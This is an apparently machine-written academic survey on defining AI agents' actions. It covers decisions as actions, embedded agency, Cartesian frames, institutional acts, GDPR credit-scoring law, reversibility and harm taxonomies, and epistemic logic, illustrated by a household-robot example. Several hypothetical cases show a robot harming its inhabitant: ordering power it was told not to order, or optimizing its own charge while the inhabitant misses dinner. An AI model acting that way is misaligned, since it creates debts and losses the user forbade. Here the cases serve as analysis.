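Hay, Russell and colleagues (2012), in *Selecting Computations*, express this as a Markov decision process. A state is the sequence of results the program has obtained so far. In each state it can run another computation at a cost c, or stop and take the option that now looks best. If there is time for only one more computation E, its value is

VOC(E) = Exp[ max μ after E ] − max μ now − c

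VOC stands for "value of computation". Each option has an expected utility μ given the results so far, and max μ is the highest of these. Exp averages over the results that E might produce.

Suppose the robot has stored the morning's cloud pictures and has a program that can work out from them, without error, whether the afternoon will be dull. The program's answer is as useful as the perfect forecast in the discussion of observation incentives, which raised the best achievable expected utility from 0.8 to 0.96, so the computation is worth 0.16 − c. A program that could only determine whether the afternoon will be sunny would be worth less. The robot's best option after the answer "not sunny" is a warning, so the average expected utility is 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.9 and the computation is worth 0.1 − c.

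The shortcut of looking only one computation ahead tends to end deliberation too early, because changing a choice often takes several results. Hay and colleagues also prove that an optimal program's expected number of computations is at most the value of perfect information divided by c. If the value of perfect information is 0.16 and each computation lowers the household's payoff by 0.01, the upper bound is 0.16 / 0.01 = 16 computations.

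The number of simulations in a single case can be much higher. In one example, one option succeeds half the time, and the other succeeds either one third or two thirds of the time, with equal probability. The program can simulate the uncertain option as often as it likes. If each simulation takes little enough computation, the program should continue as long as the numbers of successes and failures differ by at most one, and they may stay that close for any length of time. Even an optimal program therefore sometimes uses more computation on a decision than the decision justifies.

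In metareasoning, anything the agent can choose counts as an action, because the purpose is to help a designer build a program that chooses well. This is compatible with the claim that decisions change only the agent. *Learning to select computations* (2017) states that the computations in such a model "have no external effects", which is why their immediate reward is always negative. Serafini and colleagues want to know what happened to people, so they can leave out computations with no external effects.

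However, *Computing the Value of Computation for Planning* (2018) points out that a computation, whose cost is c, may use time and energy that external actions also need. If the cloud program runs until it is too late to cook early, its result is worthless, because only the silent options remain and silent waiting is at least as good as silent charging whatever the sky is like. On a dull day the inhabitant then goes hungry, but would have eaten if the robot had warned them at midday instead of calculating. Definition 2 records no action while the robot calculates, so this is another case of the problem of omissions, except that the robot was not idle.

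### Deciding as a mental action

Some philosophers regard deciding as an action. Alfred Mele holds that deciding to do something is the momentary mental action of actively forming an intention to do it. The deliberation beforehand is not part of the decision. People also acquire intentions without deciding. For example, someone who locks the front door every night intends to do so, usually without having decided to.

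The view is contested. PhilPapers, an index of philosophical research, lists whether and in what sense decisions are actions among the open questions, and it names the main positions on mental action. Storrs McCall argued in 1987 that deciding is an action. Galen Strawson claimed in 2003 that very little of mental life qualifies as action, and Andrei Buckareff replied that Strawson's account is too restrictive. Pamela Hieronymi holds that forming an intention is less than voluntary and so differs from moving one's body.

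Mele's view has a practical advantage when an agent decides *not* to do something, though whether a household robot has intentions in his sense is a separate question. Suppose one robot works out that the battery will not suffice and decides against warning the inhabitant, while a robot in another house never considers the matter. Both inhabitants miss dinner. Definition 2 cannot distinguish the robots because their effects are identical, but anyone investigating the incident would want to. Treating a decision as an action would distinguish them, since only the first robot made one.

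Serafini and colleagues can reply that the difference belongs under requirements on how decisions are reached. That is a fair answer, but an inspector who checks such a requirement has to look inside the robot, which the exclusion was supposed to make unnecessary.

### Thoughts and tool calls

Developers of language agents face this question in practice. Such an agent runs a language model in a loop, and a surrounding program executes the parts of the model's text that are formatted as commands. In 2022 Shunyu Yao and colleagues introduced ReAct, a method in which the model alternates between commands and passages of reasoning called thoughts. They added thoughts to the agent's action space but noted that a thought does not change the environment and so returns no observation. CoALA, a 2023 framework for describing language agents, similarly divides actions into external ones and internal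 ones, which include reasoning and retrieval from memory.

This wider usage makes sense because the model produces thoughts the same way it produces commands, one piece of text after another, and a poor thought can lead to a poor command. A developer who wants to improve the commands therefore has to improve the thoughts too. ReAct and CoALA still distinguish internal steps from external ones, as Serafini and colleagues do, but they count both as actions.

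Whether a thought is internal depends on what "agent" means. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* defines an AI agent as a compound software system that includes one or more models. Under that definition, a thought stays inside the agent because it passes from the model to another part of the same system. If the agent were only the model, its thoughts would leave it just as its commands do.

Some commands are also hard to classify. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* gives fetching information from a website as an example of an action, along with clicking a button. But fetching mainly changes what the agent knows, and its only effect on the website may be a new line in a log. Under the 2021 definition, it is therefore closer to an observation.

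Plans can also move from inside the agent to outside. At one of the paper's levels of autonomy, the agent drafts a plan and the user edits it before the work begins. The draft is an internal decision while it is in the agent's memory, but showing it to the user is an informative action. The household robot could have an app that displays its reasoning. The inhabitant might read there that the robot will charge at noon and that power may be short in the evening. If the inhabitant cooks early as a result, the display has served as a warning, although the robot never chose to give one, and expected utility rises from 0.5 to 0.8.

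### Agents inside their environment

These conventions mostly concern the word "action". A more basic objection is that no real agent is separate from the world. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) compares two characters. Alexei plays a video game that he sees only on the screen and affects only through the controller, so his thoughts cannot change the game unless he presses a button. Emmy lives inside the environment she wants to affect. She is made of the same material as everything else in it, and her decision is another fact about it. Agents like Emmy have no well-defined input and output channels.

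A household robot is more like Emmy. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) notes that real agents depend on their environment for resources and can be spied on, manipulated and damaged. The robot's processor uses electricity and gives off heat, and other devices may be able to read its memory. Demski and Garrabrant add that a large enough environment may contain copies of the agent or good predictions of it. If two robots run the same program and have had the same experiences, it is unclear whether one should count the other's behaviour as partly its own.

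They also show how reasoning can fail when an agent treats its decision as an ordinary fact. An agent may take a five-dollar bill or a ten-dollar bill, and it cares only about money. It knows its own program, which searches for proofs about what each choice would yield. If it finds a proof that the five yields more, it takes the five, and otherwise it takes the ten. Consider the sentence "if I take the five I get 5, and if I take the ten I get 0":

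- If the agent could prove the sentence, it would take the five.
- The first half of the sentence would then be true. So would the second half, because standard logic counts an "if" statement as true when its condition is false.
- A proof of the sentence would therefore make it true, and the agent can prove this.
- By Löb's theorem, a result in mathematical logic, any sentence for which one can prove this much is itself provable.

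Given enough time, the agent finds the proof and takes the five. The "if" of standard logic is a bad substitute for a counterfactual. An engineer who describes the robot from outside can use the intervention do(A = charge) instead. But that assumes the choice can be separated from the rest of the world, and for an embedded agent it is unclear where to separate them.

### Cartesian frames

Garrabrant, Herrmann and Lopez-Wild (2021), in *Cartesian Frames*, offer a way to describe such cuts without assuming that only one of them is correct. Let W be a set of possible worlds. A *Cartesian frame* over W is a triple

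C = (A, E, ·)

where A is the set of acts open to the agent, E is the set of states the environment may be in, and · is a function that assigns to each act a and each environment e the world a · e that results. The worlds may simply be utilities, so the table of the robot's four courses under three skies is already a Cartesian frame.

Like Savage, Garrabrant and colleagues mostly treat acts that have the same outcome in every environment as one act. Charging with a warning and waiting with a warning both give 0.8 whatever the sky, so they count as the same act in the frame of utilities. If W also includes the battery level, they are different acts.

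The same rule applies to thinking. If W records only dinner and the battery, and the thinking uses no noticeable power, then "wait after a second's thought" and "wait after an hour's thought" have identical rows and merge into one act. The exclusion of internal decisions then follows from the description of the world and needs no separate rule. If the hour's thought drains the battery, the rows differ and the thinking is part of the robot's act. Whether a computation counts therefore depends on how finely W describes the household.

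A second operation, *externalizing*, moves part of the agent's choice into the environment. If the agent chooses x and y and the environment supplies z, externalizing y gives a frame in which the agent chooses only x and the environment supplies y and z. The resulting worlds are the same. An engineer can use this to treat the robot's planning software as the agent and its motor controller as part of the environment. When the planner selects charging, it sends a signal that changes the state of the controller, which is now outside the agent, so the internal decision becomes an action even though the robot hasn't changed.

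Plans can also enter the theory through *committing*, which reduces A to a subset. A robot that has decided to wait has a smaller frame, with the same environment but fewer acts. A decision therefore changes which frame applies before any world has come about. This matches the view of Serafini and colleagues quite closely.

The theory does not yet include probabilities over environments, which Garrabrant and colleagues list as future work. A frame can therefore show that a decision might affect dinner, but not how often it would.

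### A plan that leaks

Suppose the house has an energy manager, a program that schedules the appliances. At eleven the robot decides to charge at noon. The manager reads this plan in the robot's memory and runs the washing machine earlier so that the two do not overlap. The wash uses up the reserve. Just before noon the inhabitant tells the robot to leave the battery alone, so it waits silently.

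The robot has executed nothing, but the reserve is gone and the battery is now enough only on sunny afternoons. The inhabitant's expected utility is 0.5, but it would have been 0.8 if the robot had planned to wait from the start. The decision alone has lowered it by 0.3, as much as silent charging would have.

The result under Definition 2 depends on how the manager learned of the plan. If the robot had sent the manager a schedule, the sending would be an action, since it changes the state of a device outside the robot, and the definition would give the right answer. In the example the robot sent nothing, so under the definition there is no action to attribute the loss to, and the wash counts as an event in the environment.

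The manager might instead *predict* the plan, for example from the robot's low charge and its habit of charging when low. In that case, the manager reacts to a cause of the plan. If an engineer altered this one plan by hand, the manager would still start the wash, so this decision has not leaked. If the engineer replaced the robot's whole program, however, the manager would learn the robot's new habits and change its own schedule.

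### What a decision node stands for

A decision node in a causal influence diagram normally stands for the executed choice, not an internal decision. In the household's diagram, the node has values such as "charge", and an arrow runs from it to the battery. The deliberation behind the choice appears only as the policy.

Modellers usually decide by judgement which nodes to mark as decisions. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) proposes finding these nodes by experiment. It starts from the idea that an agent is a system that would adapt its policy if its actions influenced the world differently. A rock that blocks a pipe reduces the flow of water, but it is not an agent under this definition because it would not adapt if the pipe were wider.

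In their smallest example, a mouse on ice can step left or right. It ends up where it meant to go with probability 0.75 and on the opposite side otherwise. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9 and on the left with probability 0.1. Stepping right therefore finds the cheese with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7, and stepping left with probability 0.3. If someone swaps the cheese's two probabilities and the mouse has time to learn this, it should step left.

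To represent this, Kenton and colleagues give each ordinary variable a *mechanism node*, which specifies how the variable depends on its direct causes. The mechanism node of the mouse's step is its decision rule. The procedure has three stages:

- Hold all variables but two fixed, vary one of the two, and draw an arrow if the other responds. Repeat this for every pair, mechanism nodes included.
- Examine each arrow from one mechanism node to another. Mark it as *terminal* if the response persists when the first node's variable no longer affects anything further on, but ceases when the responding node's variable no longer affects anything.
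- Label a variable as a decision if a terminal arrow enters its mechanism node, and as a utility if a terminal arrow leaves its mechanism node.

In the mouse example, the arrow from the cheese to the decision rule is terminal, but the arrow from the ice is not, because the mouse stops caring about the ice once the mouse's position no longer affects whether it gets the cheese.

Suppose the household inhabitant's working hours change, so that an early dinner is now worth 1 instead of 0.8, and the robot has a chance to learn this. A robot built to serve the inhabitant will start to warn every day, which reveals a decision. A robot rewarded only for its own charge will not react to the new hours, but it would react to a change in what it is rewarded for. A plug-in timer that starts charging at noon reacts to nothing, so its charging is not a decision by this test. The timer still drains the battery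 and can therefore affect dinner, and the definition of action does not require an agent to adapt.

Kenton and colleagues acknowledge that an existing thermostat would not adapt if its heater began to cool the room, though its designers would have built it differently had they known. The thermostat is therefore an agent only when taken together with the process that created it. They say the same of most systems trained by reinforcement learning, because their policies no longer change after training. If the household robot is such a system, the adaptation happened during training, which may have ended in a laboratory years ago, although the effects on dinner still come from the robot in the kitchen.

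The procedure is guaranteed to find the correct diagram only under strong assumptions. The agents must choose optimally in every situation, including after each experimental change, and the experimenter must be able to make any variable depend on its causes in any way. A real household robot will not satisfy these assumptions exactly.

The procedure also depends on which variables the modeller includes. If the modeller adds a variable for the robot's plan, and execution copies that plan, the procedure will label the plan as the decision and the charging as an ordinary chance variable. This is because the plan adapts to what the inhabitant values, but the way execution copies it does not. A decision node therefore stands for the executed choice only if the diagram leaves out the plan.

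Some leaks make the procedure fail altogether. In the models that Kenton and colleagues use, each ordinary variable has exactly one mechanism node among its direct causes. If the energy manager reads the robot's decision rule and drains the battery accordingly, the battery variable has two such nodes: its own mechanism and the robot's rule. The algorithm then stops and reports an error.

### The conditions for excluding decisions

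Excluding internal decisions requires a boundary between the agent and its environment, which the modeller has to draw before listing any actions. MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, writing on the AI Alignment Forum, describe separation from the environment as one of the dimensions of agency and a matter of degree, with a cell wall, skin and the encryption of internal emails as examples. In a causal graph, they express this separation through *d-separation*, a test of whether a given set of variables blocks every path along which two others could be statistically related.

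There must also be no route from the agent's internal state to the world except through its actions. Let P be the robot's plan and V any variable outside the robot. For every course of action a and any two plans p and p′, it must be the case that

Pr(V | do(P = p), do(A = a)) = Pr(V | do(P = p′), do(A = a))

An engineer can test this condition by keeping the robot's actions fixed and changing only what it had planned. Suppose the robot waits and stays silent. In a house without the energy manager, the probability of dinner is 0.8 whether the robot had planned to wait or to charge. In the house with the manager, the probability is 0.8 if the robot had planned to wait and 0.5 if it had planned to charge, so the condition fails there.

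The interventions are essential here, as with the forecast-following robot's diary, because its plans would be correlated with the battery's state even if nothing leaked.

No physical robot meets the condition exactly, because every computation warms the room a little. The condition therefore only has to hold for the variables that matter to people, to an accuracy that someone must choose. If the error is larger than that, the engineer can close the route by which the computation affects those variables, for instance by encrypting the plan so that the energy manager can't read it. If that is impossible, the engineer has to add the route to the list of actions, with its own entry in Eff, such as "lets the energy manager see its plan" or "draws power while calculating".

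## Physical, digital and institutional actions

The actions that Serafini and colleagues call physical range from moving a robot ten centimetres to booking a hotel room or buying 100 shares. All of them change the state of the world, but what changes varies a great deal, as the table shows (charging and the renamed file are additions to the paper's examples):

| Action | Matter and energy | Records | Rights and duties |
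|---|---|---|---|
| Robot moves 10 cm | its position | at most a log entry | no change |
| Robot charges | the reserve leaves the home battery | charge readings | no change |
| Assistant renames a file | negligible | the file's name | no change |
| Assistant books a room | negligible | the hotel's reservations | the guest may use the room and owes the price |
| Assistant buys 100 shares | negligible | share and bank accounts | the buyer owns the shares and no longer the money |

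A meter on the home battery shows when the robot has charged, but a share purchase can't be detected this way. The purchase physically changes only a few bits among billions. To recognise those changes as a purchase, an inspector has to know which records the stock market treats as authoritative and what effect its rules give them.

### Movement and records

*Physical AI* (2026), a monograph from Shanghai AI Laboratory, distinguishes digital from physical systems by their interface. Digital AI operates directly on text, images, software and structured records. Physical AI intervenes in physical processes and uses feedback to adjust what it does next. It can intervene by sending commands to equipment, so it doesn't need a moving body. The monograph gives the example of a system that estimates traffic conditions, changes signal timing and evaluates the resulting flow. By this standard, the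 household's energy manager is physical if it monitors the appliances it controls, while the hotel-booking assistant is digital.

The monograph also gives a practical reason for the distinction, which is that physical systems generally lack an exact, easy reset. A programmer can restart a simulation from a saved state, but nobody can do that with a spilled chemical. Still, digital actions are not always easier to undo. *The Agent Use of Agent Beings* (2026) describes commands that delete files or a database table immediately and completely, without confirmation. The household robot's charging is a physical action, and refilling the battery from the grid reverses its effect on the battery. If the inhabitant has already missed dinner, however, the refill does not undo that.

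Ding and colleagues use a different criterion, an agent's *action substrate*, which is the kind of state that its modelling, action and evaluation are mainly organised around. This state can be digital, physical or human, and these categories may overlap. An agent's substrate can differ from its interface. For example, a personal agent may arrange medical care through a browser, but the web page is not what it is trying to improve.

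This classification works well for comparing research programmes, but it sorts agents by their purpose and so can miss their other effects on people. For example, a robot rewarded only for keeping itself charged can still leave the inhabitant without dinner. The three substrates also have no separate category for rights and duties. In the paper's list of action types, booking an appointment, sending a message and operating a software tool all fall under "execute", although only some of these acts commit anyone to anything.

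### Messages that create debts

In the 1970s the philosopher John Searle described a class of speech acts that he called *declarations*. A successful declaration makes its own content true, whereas a statement such as "it is raining" is meant to fit the world and a request such as "close the window" is meant to get someone to change it. For example, a chair who says "the meeting is adjourned" thereby adjourns it. This usually requires an institution in which the speaker holds a suitable position, so a visitor could not adjourn the meeting by saying the same words.

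Searle later described the rules behind such acts as having the form "X counts as Y in context C". In an auction, raising a hand counts as making a bid. *Revisiting Constitutive Rules* distinguishes this from "bikes count as vehicles", which has the same form but only classifies something that already exists. Raising a hand creates a new fact, the bid, so a formal account has to represent change.

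Andrew Jones and Marek Sergot gave the rule a logical form in 1996. They wrote A ⇒ₛ B for "A counts as B in institution s". If this holds and A is true, then B is true within s, but other institutions need not recognise it. For instance, a religious wedding may create a marriage under a church's rules but not under the state's.

Jones and Sergot used the connective to analyse *institutional power*, the capacity to create such facts, and distinguished it from permission. In one of their cases, taken from David Makinson, a priest marries a couple against his church's instructions. The marriage is valid, even though the church may punish the priest.

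Suppose the household robot can order backup power for the evening from an electricity supplier, at a price that lowers the inhabitant's utility by 0.1. The supplier delivers only under a valid contract, and its terms say that an order from a registered device counts as the customer's own:

order sent ∧ device registered ⇒ₛ the inhabitant owes the price

If the robot charges, says nothing and places the order, dinner takes place in the evening whatever the weather and has a utility of 1 − 0.1 = 0.9. An unregistered robot can send the same message, but no contract exists, so no power arrives and the expected utility stays at 0.5. Like the priest, a registered robot that the inhabitant has told not to order anything still creates the debt if it places the order. The inhabitant's full permission does not enable an unregistered robot to create one.

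*A dynamic logic of institutional actions*, by Herzig, Lorini and Troquard, distinguishes the counts-as relation from causation. In this logic, one physical action can cause another, and an agent's role can affect what its physical actions count as. The robot's transmission causes a signal to arrive at the supplier's computer, and the signal counts as an order.

A structural causal model can include the debt as another variable, whose equation refers to the message and the registration. Unlike the battery's equation, this one can change by agreement, for example when the supplier amends its terms. An experimenter also can't normally set the debt directly, because a debt exists only if something counts as creating it. Sending the order and incurring the debt are one act under two descriptions, so an inspector who listed them as two actions would count the loss of 0.1 twice.

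Definition 2 can cover all of this if the state of the environment includes who owes what to whom. Serafini and colleagues don't say whether it does. They require a "tangible effect" on the environment or its people, which doesn't describe a debt well, but their example of a share purchase makes little sense as an action unless the state includes ownership.

### Who grants the mortgage?

Institutional facts also show which step in the 2021 paper's mortgage example is the action. Typically, a program estimates how likely the applicant is to repay, compares the estimate with a threshold and enters "approved" in the bank's records. The bank then sends an offer, the applicant accepts it, and the bank pays out the money.

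The estimate and the comparison are internal. So is the entry in the records, if the records belong to the agent and nothing else reads them. At this stage the bank can still reverse its decision, and the applicant has nothing to rely on. The action is the offer, once the bank has communicated it, because it then counts as a commitment by the bank and changes the applicant's position for the first time. Under section 130 of the German Civil Code, for example, a declaration addressed to an absent person takes effect when it reaches them.

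The grant is also an informative action, since the applicant normally learns of it, but the two effects can occur separately. If a bank employee informally tells the applicant that the system has approved the application, the applicant knows more but the bank is not committed. If the formal offer arrives by post while the applicant is on holiday, it can commit the bank before the applicant knows anything. "Informative" and "institutional" are therefore better understood as labels for effects than for actions. The same applies to "physical" and "digital", since charging moves energy and also changes a reading in the robot's memory.

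Refusing a loan creates no debt and leaves the applicant's rights largely unchanged, but it can determine whether a family moves house. An account that recorded only changes in rights and duties would omit most of a refusal's effects.

### When a score is a decision

European law covers both grants and refusals, though it uses the word "decision" more freely than Serafini and colleagues do. The EU AI Act of 2024 defines an AI system partly by its outputs, such as predictions, content, recommendations or decisions, which "can influence physical or virtual environments". The Act does not mention institutional environments, and it lists virtual ones separately from physical ones, whereas the 2021 paper classifies changes to both as "physical". The Act requires only that outputs *can* have an influence, which suits a law that has to determine in advance which systems it covers. The 2021 definition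 instead describes what a particular action changes.

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's data protection law, comes closer to defining consequential action. It gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing that "produces legal effects" concerning them or "similarly significantly affects" them. The right does not apply when the decision is necessary for a contract, authorised by law or based on explicit consent. The accompanying recital gives the automatic refusal of an online credit application as an example, so "similarly significantly affects" covers a refused applicant whose rights have not changed.

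In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually called the SCHUFA judgment after the German credit agency involved, the Court of Justice of the European Union had to determine where an automated decision takes place. A lender had refused a loan to a woman, OQ, after SCHUFA gave it negative information about her. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined how it calculates scores, but withheld the factors and their weights as a trade secret. It argued that it only supplies information and that its customers make the decisions.

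That argument closely resembles the 2021 paper's exclusion of internal decisions, since it treats the score as mere preparation for somebody else's action. The CJEU rejected it. The GDPR does not define "decision", and the judges read the word broadly enough to include calculating the probability that someone will meet their payments. They relied on the referring German court's finding that when a consumer applies to a bank for a loan, an insufficient score leads to a refusal "in almost all cases". The judges concluded that establishing the score is "in itself" a decision under Article 22 if the lender draws strongly on it.

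The judges were also concerned that treating only the bank's refusal as a decision would leave a gap in protection. The applicant could not then demand an explanation of the score from the agency, and the bank generally could not give one because it does not know how the agency calculated it.

The conflict with the 2021 definition is smaller than it looks, because SCHUFA had passed the score on. Under Definition 2, sending the score is an informative action that affects the applicant through the bank. A score that never left SCHUFA's computers would fall outside both the definition and the judgment. But the CJEU classifies the calculation as the decision, while Serafini and colleagues would classify the transmission as the action. The calculation is the better choice for explaining a score because it contains the reasons for it.

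According to Verfassungsblog (2023), a forum on constitutional law, the conclusion depends on a factual finding that the bank "draws strongly on" the score. The same score could be a decision when one lender receives it and background information when another does. The finding is causal, so the frequency of refusals alone does not establish it. Suppose a bank computes its own score from the same payment history and never looks at SCHUFA's. It would still refuse almost all applicants with low SCHUFA scores, but changing those scores would not change its decisions. The finding is about what the bank would do if the score were set to high, written do(score = high), so an analysis of past loans can support it only by accounting for what else the bank knew.

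In case C-203/22, a mobile phone operator had refused a customer a contract after an automated credit check. The Court held in February 2025 that the customer was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data. According to datenschutz notizen's *Automated credit scoring under scrutiny in Europe*, in September 2025 the Austrian data protection authority prohibited the credit agency KSV1870 from calculating and transmitting a complainant's score without the complainant's consent if the recipient uses it for an automated decision. PwC Legal reports that SCHUFA has introduced a simplified scoring model and a free account that shows consumers their score and data.

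### Classifying what a click does

An agent that operates a phone or computer may act only by tapping, swiping and typing, and the effects of these movements are hard to infer from the movements alone. *The Agent Use of Agent Beings* describes a failure called "irreversibility blindness", in which an agent treats a "Confirm Delete" button exactly like a "Next" button.

*From Interaction to Impact* (Zhang, Schoop et al., 2024) classifies the effects of phone operations. It defines an action as a whole sequence of taps that leads to a final step, such as submitting a form. It excludes passive effects, such as changes to later recommendations caused by browsing, because they are hard to quantify. Twelve experts helped refine the taxonomy in workshops, and the final version has 10 general and 35 specific categories. Some describe changes to the interface, the user or other people. Others describe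 whether the user can reverse the action, what reversing it leaves behind, and whether repeating it has the same result.

Fifteen participants then recorded 250 sequences on a virtual phone of actions they would be uncomfortable leaving to an agent. Annotators discarded 41 as incomplete and rated the rest by how much control they would want to keep. They would let an agent carry out 26.8% without asking, would want to confirm 49.3%, and would insist on doing 23.9% themselves. In samples from two older collections of phone tasks, only 7.8% of one and 1.9% of the other called for at least confirmation, so tests on those tasks would rarely include a consequential action.

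The first two annotators of each sequence chose the same overall level in 95.0% of cases. They agreed on reversibility in only 55.5%, although one might expect that to be the more objective matter. (The high figure needs some caution, because the paper also reports differences of opinion between the two upper levels.)

Five models predicted the overall level. The best result, 58.37%, came from a version of GPT-4 that could see the screens and received the taxonomy, worked examples and an instruction to reason step by step. Without that help it scored 25.84%. Always answering "confirm first" would have been correct for 49.3% of the 209 sequences, only 19 fewer than the best model got right. The models also tended to overestimate the level, and one rated clearing the history of an empty calculator as significant. All five date from 2024 or earlier, so their results reveal little about current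 systems. Better models will not remove the disagreement over reversibility, however, because it arose among people.

### Can anyone undo it?

More recent work has focused on reversibility, which applies to physical, digital and institutional actions. *When Benign Inputs Lead to Severe Harms* (2026) rates unintended actions by computer-using agents on a scale that combines reversibility with damage. Closing an application by accident scores 50 out of 100, and deleting critical files scores 100.

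*Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) sets three conditions for restoring an earlier state exactly. Somebody must have a full record of that state. The agent, or whoever it acts for, must already have the authority to restore it without another person's help. Finally, no outsider can have seen, received or acted on the changed state, so deleting a public message does not undo it if an outsider has already seen it.

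They use five classes, from R0 for actions such as reading to R4 for disclosures and anything unrecognised, and have labelled 536 tools that language agents can call, 115 of them as R4. The labels are drafts. Sufi checked 148 of them with suggestions from an AI system, and his ratings matched only 75 and were higher for 67 of the other 73. Some differences came from assumptions about whether outsiders would see the result and who could repair it, which depend on the deployment and aren't in a tool's description.

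Experiments show that restoring an earlier state can itself do damage. If an agent creates a database table, a colleague adds a row, and the agent then deletes the table, the database returns to its original state but the colleague's work is lost.

An institution's rules can make an action reversible. Suppose the electricity supplier lets customers cancel without a fee until three o'clock, and by then the robot can tell whether the afternoon is sunny. A robot that has charged can order at noon and cancel if it is. The robot sends the same message at noon as it would for a binding order, but the expected utility rises from 0.9 to 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.95, so the right to cancel is worth 0.05 to the inhabitant.

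*Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) explicitly includes legal effect in its twelve classes of action. It classifies drafting a document for a person, such as a filing, as "fully reversible", and submitting a report to a regulator as "irreversible, with legal effect". Only the submitted document counts as a filing, even if the draft has identical wording.

### Ten kinds of harm

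A classification by reversibility leaves out what kind of loss follows. *Agent DoG* (2026), which presents a set of models for monitoring agents, treats this as a separate question from where a risk comes from and how the agent goes wrong. It objects to earlier lists that put "prompt injection", instructions hidden in what an agent reads, beside "unauthorized access", because one is a source of trouble and the other is something that may result from it. Its table of real-world harms has ten categories:

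- privacy and confidentiality
- financial and economic
- security and system integrity
- physical and health
- psychological and emotional
- reputational and interpersonal
- information ecosystem and society
- public services and resources
- fairness and the allocation of opportunities
- functional and opportunity harm, for failures that fit nowhere else

If the robot charges silently on a mixed afternoon, the source is its internal logic, and the failure is a plan that did not account for a foreseeable consequence. The missed dinner is a functional harm for most people but a physical one for an inhabitant with diabetes who has already taken insulin, so the category depends on the person as well as the action. Unlike Definition 2, the scheme also covers a robot that fails to give a warning, since its failure modes include not acting when necessary.

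The table has no category for rights and duties. An unauthorised order for backup power is a financial harm because the resulting debt can be measured in money. But an assistant might accept terms under which its user gives up the right to take a complaint to court. The user loses that right as soon as the assistant clicks "agree", although no money has moved and they may never need it. The table would probably record this loss only later, under the category of whatever harm the user could not contest.

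## Informative actions and what a human knows

The 2021 definition counts a change in what a person knows as a change in the environment. When the robot warns the inhabitant that power may run short, the change that matters is in what the inhabitant knows. The warning leaves the battery's energy and everyone's rights as they were. It changes a few pixels on a phone, but a message in a language the inhabitant cannot read would change them just as much.

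Serafini and colleagues describe informative actions as providing information to a human, and say that communicating a classification changes the "knowledge state" of the person who requested it. These descriptions do not quite agree, because a robot that texts a sleeping inhabitant has provided information but has not yet changed what anyone knows. A modeller needs a formal description of knowledge to say when it has changed.

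### Knowledge in the situation calculus

Most early work on planning assumed that an agent knew everything relevant to its task. Moore (1985), in *A Formal Theory Of Knowledge and Action*, objected that agents often have to act without complete knowledge, so an agent with a plan must also check whether it has the information to carry out the plan. He represented missing information by treating the situations of the situation calculus as possible worlds. K(s, s′) means that, in situation s, the agent's knowledge leaves open that the actual situation is s′. The agent knows a sentence in s if the sentence is true in every s′ for which K(s, s′) holds.

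Course notes from the University at Buffalo (2003) list three conditions that Moore had placed on this relation in 1977:

- K(s, s). The actual situation is always among those left open, so nobody can know something false.
- If K(s, s′) and K(s′, s″), then K(s, s″). Someone who knows a thing also knows that they know it.
- If K(s, s′) and K(s, s″), then K(s′, s″). Someone who does not know a thing knows that they don't.

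At midday the household can be in one of three situations, depending on whether the afternoon will be sunny, mixed or dull. An inhabitant who has heard no forecast cannot tell these situations apart, so K connects each of them to all three.

Richard Scherl and Hector Levesque then wrote a successor state axiom for K, so that knowledge changes by the same kind of rule as the battery's reserve. Let SF(a, s) be true if action a, carried out in s, gives a positive reading. Leaving aside preconditions, the axiom is

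K(result(a, s), s″) ↔ for some s′: K(s, s′), s″ = result(a, s′), and SF(a, s′) ↔ SF(a, s)

After the action, the inhabitant considers s″ possible exactly when it results from doing a in an earlier situation that they considered possible and that would have given the same reading as the actual situation. Suppose the robot has worked out from the morning's cloud pictures whether the afternoon will be dull, and reports the answer. The reading is "not dull" in the sunny and mixed situations and "dull" in the dull one. If the afternoon will in fact be mixed, the inhabitant rules out the dull situation because it would have given a different reading. They then know that the afternoon will not be dull, but not whether it will be sunny or mixed.

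For a purely physical action, the modeller makes SF true in every situation, so the action rules none out. Scherl and Levesque separated physical and informative actions strictly. *Towards Bridging the Gap between High-Level Reasoning and Execution on Robots* (2024) explains that they required every action to affect either the external world or the agent's knowledge, but not both. According to Son and Baral (2001), Scherl and Levesque also proved that their knowledge-producing actions change no fluent except the knowledge fluent.

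Under this axiom, after the robot charges, every situation the inhabitant considers possible has the form result(charge, s′), and the reserve is gone in all of them. The inhabitant therefore knows that the reserve is gone, even if the robot charged silently while they were out. *Behaviour Explanation via Causal Analysis of Mental States* (2022) states the underlying assumption that everyone can observe which actions occur, even if they cannot observe the effects. This is reasonable for a robot tracking its own movements, but it excludes the case where the robot charges without people knowing and they miss dinner as a result.

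### Announcements that delete worlds

Dynamic epistemic logic describes knowledge with a set of possible worlds and, for each person, a relation showing which worlds that person cannot tell apart. Its simplest action is the *public announcement*, a statement that everyone hears, and that everyone knows everyone has heard. *Contextual Epistemic Logic* (2009) gives the standard rule:

M, w ⊨ [φ]ψ if and only if: if M, w ⊨ φ, then M|φ, w ⊨ ψ

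M is the model, w is the actual world, and ⊨ means "makes true". The expression [φ]ψ means that ψ holds after somebody announces φ. The smaller model M|φ keeps only the worlds in which φ was true before the announcement. In the household example, M has the worlds sunny, mixed and dull, and the inhabitant cannot tell them apart. The true announcement "it will not be dull" removes the dull world, so the inhabitant then considers only sunny and mixed possible.

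Baltag, Moss and Solecki (2022), in *Logics for Epistemic Actions*, the long-delayed journal version of a 1998 paper, discuss a law that connects knowledge after an announcement with knowledge before it:

[φ]□ψ ↔ (φ → □[φ]ψ)

The box □ means "the hearer knows that". If φ is true, the hearer will know ψ after φ is announced exactly when they already know that ψ would hold after the announcement. A robot with a good model of what the inhabitant knows now can therefore calculate, before sending a warning, what it would teach them. A group can also have *common knowledge*, in which everyone knows something, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on without end. Baltag and colleagues point out that no law of the same form exists for common knowledge, so they need a separate rule of inference.

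The muddy children puzzle depends on common knowledge. Some children have mud on their foreheads, and each child can see every forehead except their own. Their father says that at least one of them is muddy and asks the muddy ones to step forward. He repeats the request until they do. In the version in *Inferentialist Public Announcement Logic* (2024), if n children are muddy, they step forward after the nth request.

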